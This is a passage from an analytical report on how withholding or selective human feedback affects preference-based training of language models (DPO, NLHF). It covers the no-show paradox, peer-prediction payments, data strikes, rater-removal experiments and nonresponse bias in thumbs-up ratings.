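A user can act strategically by withholding only some of their feedback. In the earlier DPO example, the newcomer got the best result by truthfully reporting the two comparisons that involved their favourite and skipping the third.

Elections have the same problem when voters can leave part of a ballot blank. Fishburn and Brams (1984), in *Manipulability of voting by sincere truncation of preferences*, call this sincere truncation and show that any procedure immune to it must sometimes pass over a Condorcet winner. *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox* finds that whether truncation helps the voter can depend on how officials count the blanks. For example, under Borda's rule, a voter who prefers answer A to B and B to C might name only A. The modified Borda count in the last row gives a voter's top answer one point for each answer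 the voter ranks.

| Ballot and how blanks count | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only A, blanks get the fewest points | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only A, blanks share the remaining points | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Only A, blanks get the most points left | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A, modified Borda count | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

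If B is A's main rival, naming only A helps in the second and third rows, but in the last two rows it doesn't help and it reduces A's lead over C.

Proportional Borda, the rule from Holliday and colleagues that passes both involvement tests, treats a skipped comparison as in the third row. Under this rule, a full ranking never hurts a user's favourite, but a partial ranking may help it more. Suppose the user's favourite, A, starts out as likely as B, C has a negligible chance, and each point has a weight of η = 0.2. A full ranking raises A's chance from 50 to 55 per cent, while skipping the comparison between B and C raises it to 57 per cent.

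Calling two answers equal can affect training differently from skipping the comparison. In Holliday and colleagues' version of NLHF, a tie counts towards the number of people who compared the pair, but a skip doesn't. If six people prefer A and four prefer B, A's margin is 0.20. An eleventh person who calls them equal reduces it to 0.18, while one who skips leaves it unchanged. DPO ignores both ties and skips. A user with no preference therefore needs to know the training method to tell whether it matters which option they choose.

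### Paying for honest effort

In economics, a mechanism is individually rational if taking part leaves everyone at least as well off as staying out. The participation property applies this idea to voting rules, where voters are not paid and voting is assumed to take no effort. A chatbot user who declines to rate still gets the model that other people's ratings produce, whereas someone who declines an ordinary contract usually avoids its consequences. A payment for rating therefore has to cover the difference between the user's effort and their small share of the improvement that their ratings bring.

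How strict the requirement is depends on what people know when they decide. A mechanism might guarantee that no one regrets taking part once they see everyone's reports, or only that taking part is worthwhile on average for someone who knows their own preferences but not other people's. The examples of the no-show paradox violate the first guarantee, but whether ordinary users would ever choose to abstain depends more on the second. Even for instant-runoff voting, Mohsin leaves a full analysis of strategic abstention under partial information to future work.

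In the example with 10,000 users, paying 101 people 2 cents each would cover their effort and cost far less than the $480 their feedback would produce. But people could collect a flat payment by clicking at random. Peer prediction tries to prevent this by comparing people's answers when the developer doesn't know the right ones. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses three people's comparisons among three items. It assumes that if one person prefers salmon to tuna, another is more likely to rank salmon above eel than tuna above eel. To reward informative answers, it gives the first person a bonus if the second ranks salmon above eel and a penalty if the third ranks tuna above eel. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, more than 75 per cent received a positive payment when everyone was truthful, compared with about 50 per cent when everyone answered at random.

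Most such schemes make honesty best on average. This isn't enough if, for example, raters get a bonus only above a certain score, because they might then prefer a strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of reaching the threshold. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore required that honesty give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score, and designed a mechanism that achieves this for yes-or-no judgements. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, did so for rankings by paying each person according to how many pairs they order the same way as one randomly chosen peer. Their mechanism works even if each person ranks only some of the items.

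The proof for rankings assumes that a person's own ranking helps predict other people's, as it does when everyone's ranking is a noisy version of a shared one. A user who knows that their taste is rare could earn more by reporting the popular opinion, or might decide not to take part. Peer prediction therefore suits judgements of quality better than disagreements about values. It pays raters according to their score, but someone who cares about the final model may still lie and accept a lower payment.

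Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model both the effort and the truthfulness of AI annotators. They propose a framework, Acyclic Peer Agreement, but have not yet proved that it has the properties they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that such mechanisms matter before anyone trains a reward model, because they affect which preferences developers observe. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, consider payments to be often impractical in real applications.

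### What a group can gain by withholding

A data strike is an organised refusal to give a company data. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) lists it as one form of data leverage, alongside deliberately corrupting data and choosing where to contribute it. A company usually won't notice one person's missing rating, but a group can withhold information that the company can't get elsewhere.

In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) studied strikes in which people ask a company to delete data it has already used. They start with a simple classifier that memorises labels. There are two equally common kinds of case, and the classifier gets every case of a kind right if it has seen one example of that kind. Deleting only some examples of one kind therefore has no effect, but deleting all of them makes the classifier guess on half of all cases, which raises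 its error rate from 0 to 25 per cent.

Suppose the strikers can delete half as many examples as the company expects to collect. By chance, the dataset usually has more examples of one kind than of the other. People who coordinate and can see the whole dataset delete the less common kind first, and in a large dataset they succeed about 75 per cent of the time. People acting separately don't know which kind is less common and succeed about 50 per cent of the time. Coordination increases the expected rise in error by half, from 12.5 to 18.75 percentage points. In another example, people acting separately did about 6 per cent more damage when they could watch the model change between requests.

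These figures are for the most damaging strategy, which doesn't necessarily give the strikers a better model. In this classifier, the errors are all on the kind of case whose data was removed. If speakers of a minority language deleted all their data, for example, the model would get worse at their language. Such a strike benefits them only if the company makes a concession worth more than the loss, and the company has little reason to make one if it can buy similar data. But a group whose preferences already have almost no effect loses little by striking. In the example of 10,000 users, B's 4,000 supporters would lose at most the 1.7 per cent of replies in which the model gives B.

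A group can sometimes get a better model by withholding feedback, even if the company makes no concessions. In the DPO example with an extremely lopsided starting model, ten people with the newcomer's ranking would all be better off if none of them voted. An agreement to stay silent could hold, because the first person to break it would make their own favourite less likely. They would need to know the other people's rankings, the training method and the starting model's probabilities to know that the agreement was worth making.

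## Experiments that add or remove raters

The theorems about DPO and NLHF prove that some combinations of rankings and starting probabilities leave a person worse off for taking part, but not how often this happens in practice. Holliday and colleagues looked for such cases in real rankings of AI answers. They removed one person at a time, worked out what each training method would do with and without that person's ranking, and then trained some models to check the results.

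### Removing one person's ranking

The rankings come from CoVal, a dataset that OpenAI collected from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompts as synthetic and value-sensitive. One asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. A language model wrote answers representing different points of view, and participants ranked four of them for each prompt. According to OpenAI, each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. Some prompts have two sets of rankings, labelled "world" and "personal", so Holliday and colleagues had 1,399 sets from 1,078 prompts. The average set included about 17 people.

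They took the starting probabilities from three open base models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo, and rescaled each model's probabilities for the four answers to add up to one. For each person who ranked a single answer first or last, they calculated how that answer's probability after training would change if the person had given no ranking. They called a set sensitive if removing someone changed such a probability by at least 1 percentage point. A set contained an involvement failure if taking part made someone's favourite answer less likely, or their least favourite more likely, by at least that much.

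The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest figure among the three models.

| Method and setting | Sensitive sets | Sets with a failure | Share of sensitive sets | Share of all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 195–219 | 0–1 | 0–0.5% | 0–0.1% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 105–158 | 16–22 | 14–20% | 1.2–1.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 67–85 | 12–18 | 18–22% | 0.9–1.4% |
| NLHF, τ = 0.0005 | 190–201 | 29–36 | 15–18% | 2.1–2.6% |
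| NLHF, τ = 0.01 | 110–148 | 5–15 | 4–10% | 0.4–1.1% |
| NLHF, τ = 0.1 | 60–71 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Across all the settings tested, between 13 and 219 sets were sensitive to the removal of one person. In a related test, where a person moved an answer up or down instead of leaving, the number reached 332.

Holliday and colleagues consider the share of sensitive sets more relevant than the share of all sets, because they find it hardly reassuring if failures are rare only because one person seldom makes a difference. For someone deciding whether to rate an answer, though, the share of all sets, in the last column, is the better guide. It still overstates the risk to that person, because a set counts as a failure if taking part hurts even one of its 17 or so members. With Mistral-Nemo and β = 0.1, 22 of the 1,320 sets that DPO can handle contained a failure. If each failure affected one person,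 that is about one ranking in a thousand.

One person seldom made a difference, mainly because the starting models were hard to change. At β = 0.1, only 154 to 199 of the 1,320 sets had rankings that together shifted at least 1 per cent of the probability between answers. There were about two-thirds to four-fifths as many sensitive sets. This suggests that a single person often had a noticeable effect where feedback changed the model at all.

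The settings matter, and the theory helps explain why. At β = 0.005, DPO raises the answers' strengths to the 200th power, so almost any starting model ends up giving nearly all the probability to the strongest answer. When every rater ranks every answer, that answer is the Borda winner, and Borda's rule cannot produce the no-show paradox. For NLHF, the CoVal rankings contained no failures of this size at τ = 0.1, but they contained some at values close to the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used.

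### How much a person could lose

Among sets with a failure, the median size was mostly between 5 and 10 percentage points. A few were much larger, especially under DPO.

In one case, with Mistral-Nemo as the starting model and β set to 0.1, adding one person's ranking to the training data cut the trained model's probability of giving their first choice from 87 to 27 per cent. If the person valued their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, taking part could have left them better off only if they valued their second choice at 0.83 or more.

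A small change in the fitted strengths can have this effect. The odds of b against the other three answers fell by a factor of 19. If one of those answers gained nearly all the probability b lost, b's strength relative to it needed to fall by only about a quarter, because β = 0.1 raises the ratio of their strengths to the tenth power.

In a more extreme case, Qwen2.5 initially gave one answer, again labelled b, almost every time. Training on the other people's rankings alone would have reduced b's probability to 7 per cent. When one more person's ranking was added, which placed b last, the probability after training was 99.9 per cent. That person would almost certainly have been better off giving no ranking.

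Both cases depended on extremely uneven starting probabilities. In the first, Mistral-Nemo gave one answer 99.99997 per cent of the time and answer b about once in 77 trillion. In the second, the rarest answer had a probability of about 2 × 10^−38. When Holliday and colleagues gave all four answers equal starting probabilities, they found only negligible failures for DPO. As a compromise, they also tried taking the square root of each starting probability and rescaling. Every type of failure still occurred, but some became smaller.

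It isn't clear how typical such lopsidedness is. Large gaps are normal between long answers, but a different model wrote the CoVal answers, so some of them may be far less probable under a base model than anything it would generate.

Under NLHF, a rater's feedback can make their favourite answer less likely even when all answers start with equal probability. For one prompt, six people ranked the answers, and one of them ranked answer a first, with no ties. With τ = 0.01, adding that person's ranking lowered a's probability from 23 to 4 per cent.

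### Checking the formulas with real training

All these figures come from formulas that describe a perfectly trained model. To test the formula for DPO, Holliday and colleagues trained each base model at β = 0.1, separately on each set of rankings that the formula predicted would noticeably change the model's probabilities. The formula predicted 67 involvement failures across the three models, and 65 of them appeared in the trained models at a size of at least 1 percentage point.

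This is strong evidence that the failures don't occur only in the mathematics, but the test favoured the formula in two ways. The team chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by how closely pilot runs matched the formula. Each run also used only one prompt. When they trained Qwen2.5 on 154 sets at once, its probabilities differed more from the formula's predictions, especially for prompts where the formula predicted a large change. Developers train on many prompts together, so their models probably follow the formula even less closely. That could remove some failures and create others, since a comparison can also change a model's answers to unrelated prompts.

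The NLHF formula predicted real training less well. Holliday and colleagues trained with Nash-MD, a practical method for approximating NLHF. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. In some cases, though, the formula gave nearly all the probability to a popular answer that had started near zero, while the trained model moved to a different answer that had started out more likely. Involvement failures were infrequent and generally small.

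The order in which people gave feedback had a much larger effect. Holliday and colleagues split the people in each set into two groups and applied NLHF to one group's rankings and then the other's. At τ = 0.01, reversing the order changed the final probabilities by at least 1 percentage point in 18 to 21 per cent of sets, and the median change in those sets was at least 35 points. For one prompt, the final model always gave the same answer, but which answer depended on which group came first. When the team trained models with Nash-MD, large differences also appeared in at least a third of the predicted cases.

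### From 17 raters to millions of users

One person in 17 has far more weight than one user of a product with millions. In the earlier DPO example with ten people, an eleventh person's ranking lowered their favourite's chance from 50 to 11 per cent at β = 0.1. If 10,000 people hold the same views in the same proportions, one more such ranking lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

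But if 1,000 people with that ranking join the 10,000, the chance falls to 11 per cent again. DPO's fitted strengths and NLHF's margins depend only on the proportion of people with each ranking. Removing one of 17 people from a CoVal set therefore has the same effect as removing 6 per cent of a much larger population, if everyone removed shares that person's ranking. For a product with millions of users, the CoVal results are weak evidence that one person can gain by withholding feedback, but better evidence that a like-minded group sometimes can.

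Fewer than seventeen people may also ever judge some kinds of answer, since only a handful of users may give feedback relevant to an unusual request. The number of people who effectively share a decision depends on how widely the model generalises from each judgement.

### When a few votes decide a ranking

Individual votes can matter even when there are many of them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each AI model's overall strength. The team looked for the fewest votes they could delete to change the top-ranked model. In a set of 57,477 votes, deleting two swapped the two versions of GPT-4 at the top.

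Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so the team estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then deleted the votes that contributed most and refitted the models' strengths to confirm that the order had changed. The changes they report are therefore real, although smaller sets of votes might sometimes be enough to change the order.

| Comparisons | Deletions that changed first place | Share of the total |
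|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena, web design | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, answers that use web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most robust of the AI rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely.

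In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, the second-placed version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. A Bradley–Terry fit lowers a model's score unusually sharply for such surprising defeats. The two people who voted against this version of GPT-4 moved it from first place to second, as one would expect, so their votes are not examples of the no-show paradox.

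The deletions are also worst cases, which the team found by searching all the votes. People who skip a vote for their own reasons are unlikely to be the few whose votes change the ranking. When two models are almost tied, they can swap places with hardly any change in their scores, and a reward model trained without the deleted votes would barely differ from one trained on all of them. The swap matters more when a developer uses votes to choose which of two candidates to release, as OpenAI has done in small trials, because a few missing votes between close candidates could decide which model everyone gets.

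### When the feedback comes from one social group

Removing one person at a time reveals little about what happens when most of a social group is missing. Ali, Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, where they trained separate models on different groups' feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a model without safety filters so that people would see some objectionable ones.

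The team then used DPO to train models on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups, and repeated each comparison with seven base models. These were the average differences:

| Feedback used for training | Quality measured | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
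| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Ali and colleagues describe these as differences of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's feedback. Training on emotional awareness ratings raised the emotional awareness score by only 0.083, and the choice of political or ethnic group made a difference more than half that large.

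If one of these groups stopped giving feedback, the model would presumably move towards what the others prefer. The experiment probably overstates that change, because it replaced one group entirely with another. If a model trained on feedback from both sexes were halfway in toxicity between the models trained on each, losing all of the women's feedback would raise toxicity by less than 2 percentage points.

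The experiment doesn't show whether the silent group would be worse off by its own standards. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time. But the groups disagreed about what counts as emotional awareness, and Black participants rated the same answers 44 per cent higher on it than white participants did. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might therefore get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini and still suit them better. Finding out would have required asking each group which trained model it preferred.

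A group's feedback also doesn't represent all its members. Agreement on toxicity ratings among people in the same group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Equalising the numbers of men and women won't correct for differences between the women who give feedback and those who don't.

#### Leaving out people who disagree

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters, some of which discard ratings. Each answer had about three raters, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases.

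| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information. Some of the gap may arise simply because requiring full agreement discards most of the data. Data loss is a weaker explanation for the difference between averages and majority ratings, since both combine several judgements into one. Averages still reduced toxicity considerably more than majority ratings did, probably because they keep some of the minority's view.

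How much a minority loses by staying silent depends on how the developer uses ratings. Under majority rule, a minority that is always outvoted changes nothing by withholding feedback. If the developer uses every rating or averages them, the minority's silence removes information that would have changed the model.

### When people with unsettled views drop out

Some people who skip a rating may have no settled opinion. The swing voter's curse suggests they can sensibly leave the decision to people who know more, but this assumes both groups want the same thing. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out less consistent raters can shift the overall result in one direction.

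The experiment used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to help with various requests. For each person, it measured how much the ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation among random selections of that person's ratings. A low ratio meant that the person gave similar ratings to requests on the same theme.

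The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points higher on average. For 18.6 per cent of requests, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, the verdict changed for 17 requests when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Any rule that turns scores into a yes or no will produce some changes like these, because a small shift in scores can change the verdict when the raters are almost evenly divided.

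Consistency in this sense is an imperfect sign of a real preference. Two requests about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues have more direct evidence that some ratings reveal little about a person's preferences. In another dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. For pairs of requests the team judged equivalent, 17 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

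If people with unsettled views stopped rating, the remaining ratings would be less noisy but stricter about harm. A model trained on them would probably refuse more requests. People whose permissive ratings were close to random might lose nothing. Those who really wanted a more permissive model would get one they liked less, and everyone else who wanted one would lose the support of those ratings.

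A developer could not easily make up for their absence by recruiting people with similar backgrounds, because age, sex, ethnicity, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

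## Observed feedback rates and the bias from users who do not respond

The people in the CoVal experiments had agreed to rank answers, but users of a product can ignore the rating buttons, and most do. Users who leave ratings are often different from those who don't, so their ratings can make users as a whole look happier or unhappier than they are.

### How often users rate

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports how often Google's developers rated an AI coding assistant's replies, each of which came with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, a random sample of 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, totalling about 36,000 turns, and rated only about 200 replies. Nam and colleagues think developers have little reason to interrupt their work to rate replies. The sample excluded developers who made ten requests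 or fewer, so it doesn't cover people who tried the assistant and soon gave up.

People respond more often when asked. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) studied online chats between Samsung's customers and human support agents, each of which ended with a one-question survey. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for genetic analysis, in which 11 participants gave feedback on each analysis they completed. Even the least responsive participant gave feedback six times in nine conversations. But *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) reports that when LinkedIn showed a survey link in its mobile apps, the response rate was no higher than for Google's thumbs buttons.

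| Setting | What users could give | How often they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI chatbot | A "Love" reaction | About 0.1% of messages |
| Google's coding assistant | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| LinkedIn's mobile apps | An answer to a survey | About 0.6% |
| Samsung's support chats | One to five stars | 16.2% of chats |
| Genetic analysis trial | Feedback on each analysis | 96 times in 111 conversations (86.5%) |

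Google's two figures differ because one click makes a whole conversation count as rated. The Meta figure covers only one kind of positive reaction and leaves out thumbs clicks.

### Which replies get ratings

Han and colleagues observed that love reactions on Meta AI cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing. People often use the heart to end a conversation warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people use thumbs-up ratings the same way on a chatbot for role-play and making images, among other things. Users of that chatbot also tend to leave a clarifying question unrated and rate the concrete answer that follows, even though the question may have made the answer possible. Meta AI users rarely react positively to a refusal, even when the model was right to refuse. A reply's chance of getting a rating therefore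 depends on its role in the conversation as well as its quality.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analysed 563,612 interactions that Claude users had rated. Thumbs-up made up 73 to 76 per cent of the ratings in the last three months of 2024 and about 84 per cent by October 2025. The team drew roughly the same number of interactions from almost every month, so the sample doesn't show how many users gave ratings or whether that number grew.

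Sharma and colleagues warn that users choose whether to rate, and may do so mainly when a reply is notably good or bad, and that trends in the ratings may reflect changes in who rates. For instance, as a model gets better at coding, fewer people may click thumbs-down on code that fails, so other subjects will make up more of the rated conversations. Over the period, software development's share of rated interactions fell, while the shares for mental health and personal relationships grew.

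A developer can learn little about satisfaction from the share of thumbs-up without knowing who rates. The 73 per cent share in December 2024 would fit a true satisfaction rate of 89 per cent if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, or 47 per cent if satisfied users were three times as likely. The later rise to 84 per cent could have happened with no change in satisfaction if satisfied users had become about twice as likely to rate, relative to dissatisfied ones, as before.

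### Whether raters are happier or unhappier than others

Samsung customers who rated their chats seem to have been much happier than those who did not. Of those who left a rating, 79.7 per cent gave at least three stars out of five. Park and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise dissatisfied customers from the wording and pauses of rated chats, then applied it to the unrated ones. Nobody asked the customers who left no rating, but the network estimated that only 45.5 per cent of them were satisfied or neutral, which suggests that many unhappy customers left without rating. Three people who read 100 of the unrated chats agreed with the network only modestly, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

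LinkedIn also heard more from its happier users. Members actively looking for a job were six times as likely as other members to answer the survey, and their scores were 22 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100. But Duan and colleagues point out that people who dislike a redesign are more likely to respond to a survey about the new version than about the old one. A developer who compares ratings before and after releasing a new model could therefore see them drop mostly because different people responded.

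Unhappy users can also dominate the ratings of AI models. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a product whose estimated quality was 34 per cent from raw feedback and 83 per cent after correction. The corrected figure comes from their earlier description of the method, so it is weaker evidence than a survey of users who gave no feedback would be.

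People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to post online reviews than people with moderate ones, according to the research that Zhu, Lo and colleagues (2022) review in *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions*. The average rating can still be accurate when the raters are unrepresentative. Suppose 10 per cent of users love a product, 10 per cent hate it and the rest find it acceptable. If the people with strong feelings respond at 1 per cent and the others at 0.1 per cent, the two extremes cancel out in the average, but 71 per cent of the ratings come from people with strong feelings. A developer who trains an AI on ratings like these learns mostly from replies that provoked a strong reaction.

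### How large the bias can be

Survey researchers call the gap between what respondents say and what everyone would have said nonresponse bias. Let p be a user's chance of responding and y their opinion, with 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied. Someone who is twice as likely to respond counts twice as much in the expected result, so with many users the average opinion among respondents is close to

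(average of p × y) / (average of p).

Subtracting the true average of y gives

bias = Cov(p, y) / (average of p).

The covariance, Cov(p, y), is the average of p × y minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when satisfied users are more likely to respond and negative when dissatisfied users are. If the chance of responding is unrelated to opinion, the covariance is zero and there is no bias, however few people respond.

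Duan and colleagues give a simpler version for a population divided into people who respond and people who don't. The bias is then the share who don't respond times the difference between the two groups' average opinions. If the Samsung estimates are right, the bias there was 0.838 × (79.7 − 45.5), or about 29 percentage points, and only 51 per cent of all customers were satisfied or neutral.

Suppose that 80 per cent of a chatbot's users are satisfied and rate 0.3 per cent of its replies, while the dissatisfied 20 per cent rate 1 per cent. A million replies then produce about 2,400 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down, so only 55 per cent of the ratings are positive. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the share would still be 55 per cent if both groups became ten times as likely to respond. Three users picked at random would give a better estimate of satisfaction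 if they all answered, with a typical error of 23 percentage points instead of 25.

By the same arithmetic, unequal response rates can reverse a majority. Suppose 20 per cent of users prefer answer B and respond to 3 per cent of the comparisons they see, while the other 80 per cent prefer A and respond to 0.5 per cent. Out of 100,000 comparisons, B gets 600 votes and A gets 400, so the minority casts 60 per cent of the votes. Under the earlier Bradley–Terry formulas, with β = 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives B 98 per cent of the time. If everyone had responded, it would have given A almost every time. The two sides would tie if the majority's response rate rose from 0.5 to 0.75 per cent.

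Bias matters less for training than for measuring satisfaction if it affects all the answers to a prompt equally. Suppose the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its odds of getting a thumbs-up rather than a thumbs-down, and dissatisfied users are always k times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Every answer's reward is then too low by log k, but the trained model is the same because training depends only on the differences between rewards.

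The bias does harm when k differs between answers, for example if satisfied users are less likely to rate clarifying questions. In the example above, a full answer that satisfies 80 per cent of users gets 55 per cent positive ratings. Suppose a clarifying question also satisfies 80 per cent of users, but only 0.1 per cent of those satisfied users rate it, instead of 0.3 per cent. Only 29 per cent of its ratings are then positive, and a reward model trained on them would score such questions as if users disliked them.

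### What comparisons remove

Asking people to compare two answers removes the effect of how generous each rater is. Suppose two people think A is one point better than B. The generous one would give A 5 and B 4, and the strict one would give them 3 and 2. If the generous person rates only B and the strict person rates only A, B gets the higher score, even though either of them would pick A in a direct comparison.

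Single ratings can be almost useless because some people score more generously than others. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), paid workers scored single answers from 1 to 5, and a model that used the text and the workers' eye and mouse movements could explain only about 5 per cent of the variation in the scores. Some workers seemed to score higher than others, and workers rarely changed their score within a session. Comparisons were biased in a different way. When workers also compared each answer with the one before, they preferred the current one 70 per cent of the time. A developer who shows two answers side by side can randomise their positions, so that a habit of choosing one side favours neither answer.

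Since both answers respond to the same prompt, a comparison also removes the advantage of appearing in a pleasant conversation. It does not make the people who answer representative. Let p_A be the response rate among people who prefer A, and p_B the rate among people who prefer B. With enough data on a single pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives

fitted gap = true gap + log(p_A / p_B),

where the gap is A's score minus B's. In the example with the 20 per cent minority, the true gap is log 4, or 1.39. The response rates add log(0.5/3), or −1.79, so the fitted gap is −0.41 and B comes out ahead. The added term is zero if both sides respond equally often, even if they do so very rarely.

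People who see little difference between two answers may also skip the question, which makes opinion look more one-sided than it is. If 30 per cent of users prefer A, 20 per cent prefer B and half have no preference, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons when those with no preference skip. If they had to choose and picked at random, A would win 55 per cent.

### Giving some ratings more weight

If a developer knows how likely each user was to respond, it can correct the bias with inverse-propensity weighting. This method multiplies each rating by 1/p, where p is the user's probability of responding, so that the rating also represents similar users who did not respond. In the example with 55 per cent positive ratings, each thumbs-up gets a weight of about 333 and each thumbs-down a weight of 100. The 2,400 thumbs-up then represent 800,000 replies and the 2,000 thumbs-down represent 200,000,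 which restores the true figure of 80 per cent.

But this calculation uses the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, and a developer can't observe those without knowing what the users who don't respond think. So it has to estimate p from things it knows about everyone, such as their country, how often they use the product or the topic of the conversation. The correction is complete only if, within each group of users who share these characteristics, people who respond have the same opinions on average as people who don't.

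Duan and colleagues weighted LinkedIn's responses by how active members were and whether they were looking for a job. This lowered the score for the United States by 6.5 points and Germany's by 10.9. A more elaborate statistical model gave almost the same results, but it relied on much the same information about members, so the agreement doesn't show that the assumption behind both methods was right. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much bias remained, and that finding out would usually require another way of reaching the members who didn't respond.

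Morandi and Viswanathan tested what happens when the assumption fails. They started with a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored AI answers, and counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored at least 7 out of 10, as 62.5 per cent did. They then hid most of the scores to imitate sparse feedback, with response rates that varied between 18 topics. In some versions, they also made dissatisfied users more likely to respond. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth, in percentage points.

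| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to respond | Raw ratings | Weighted by topic | With added assumptions about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting by topic was almost exact when only the topic affected who responded. It failed when satisfaction did too, because dissatisfied users were over-represented among each topic's respondents.

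More feedback of the same kind can't solve this, because each topic supplies only two useful counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but there are three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the response rates of the satisfied and the dissatisfied. Suppose 100,000 replies on a topic receive 240 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. Those counts could mean that 80 per cent of users were satisfied and responded at 0.3 per cent, while the others responded at 1 per cent. The same counts would result if only half were satisfied and responded at 0.48 per cent, while the others responded at 0.4 per cent.

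Morandi and Viswanathan therefore added assumptions about the response rates. The last column of the table assumes that satisfied users respond about 7 per cent of the time and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to respond, with some margin for error in both figures. They argue that any company can get these numbers from its own feedback statistics, but those statistics show only how many replies got a thumbs-up, which depends on both how many users were satisfied and how willing they were to click.

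The test also favoured the method, because satisfied users in the simulation did respond 7 per cent of the time on average. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the added assumptions made the estimate worse than the raw ratings. The method discarded nearly half the answers because their prompts didn't fit any topic, so its estimate would leave out users with unusual requests.

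No weighting can represent people who never respond. Weighting is also unreliable for people who respond very rarely. A rating from someone with a 0.01 per cent chance of responding has to count as 10,000 ratings, so a few careless clicks can change the result.

### Learning from copies and clicks

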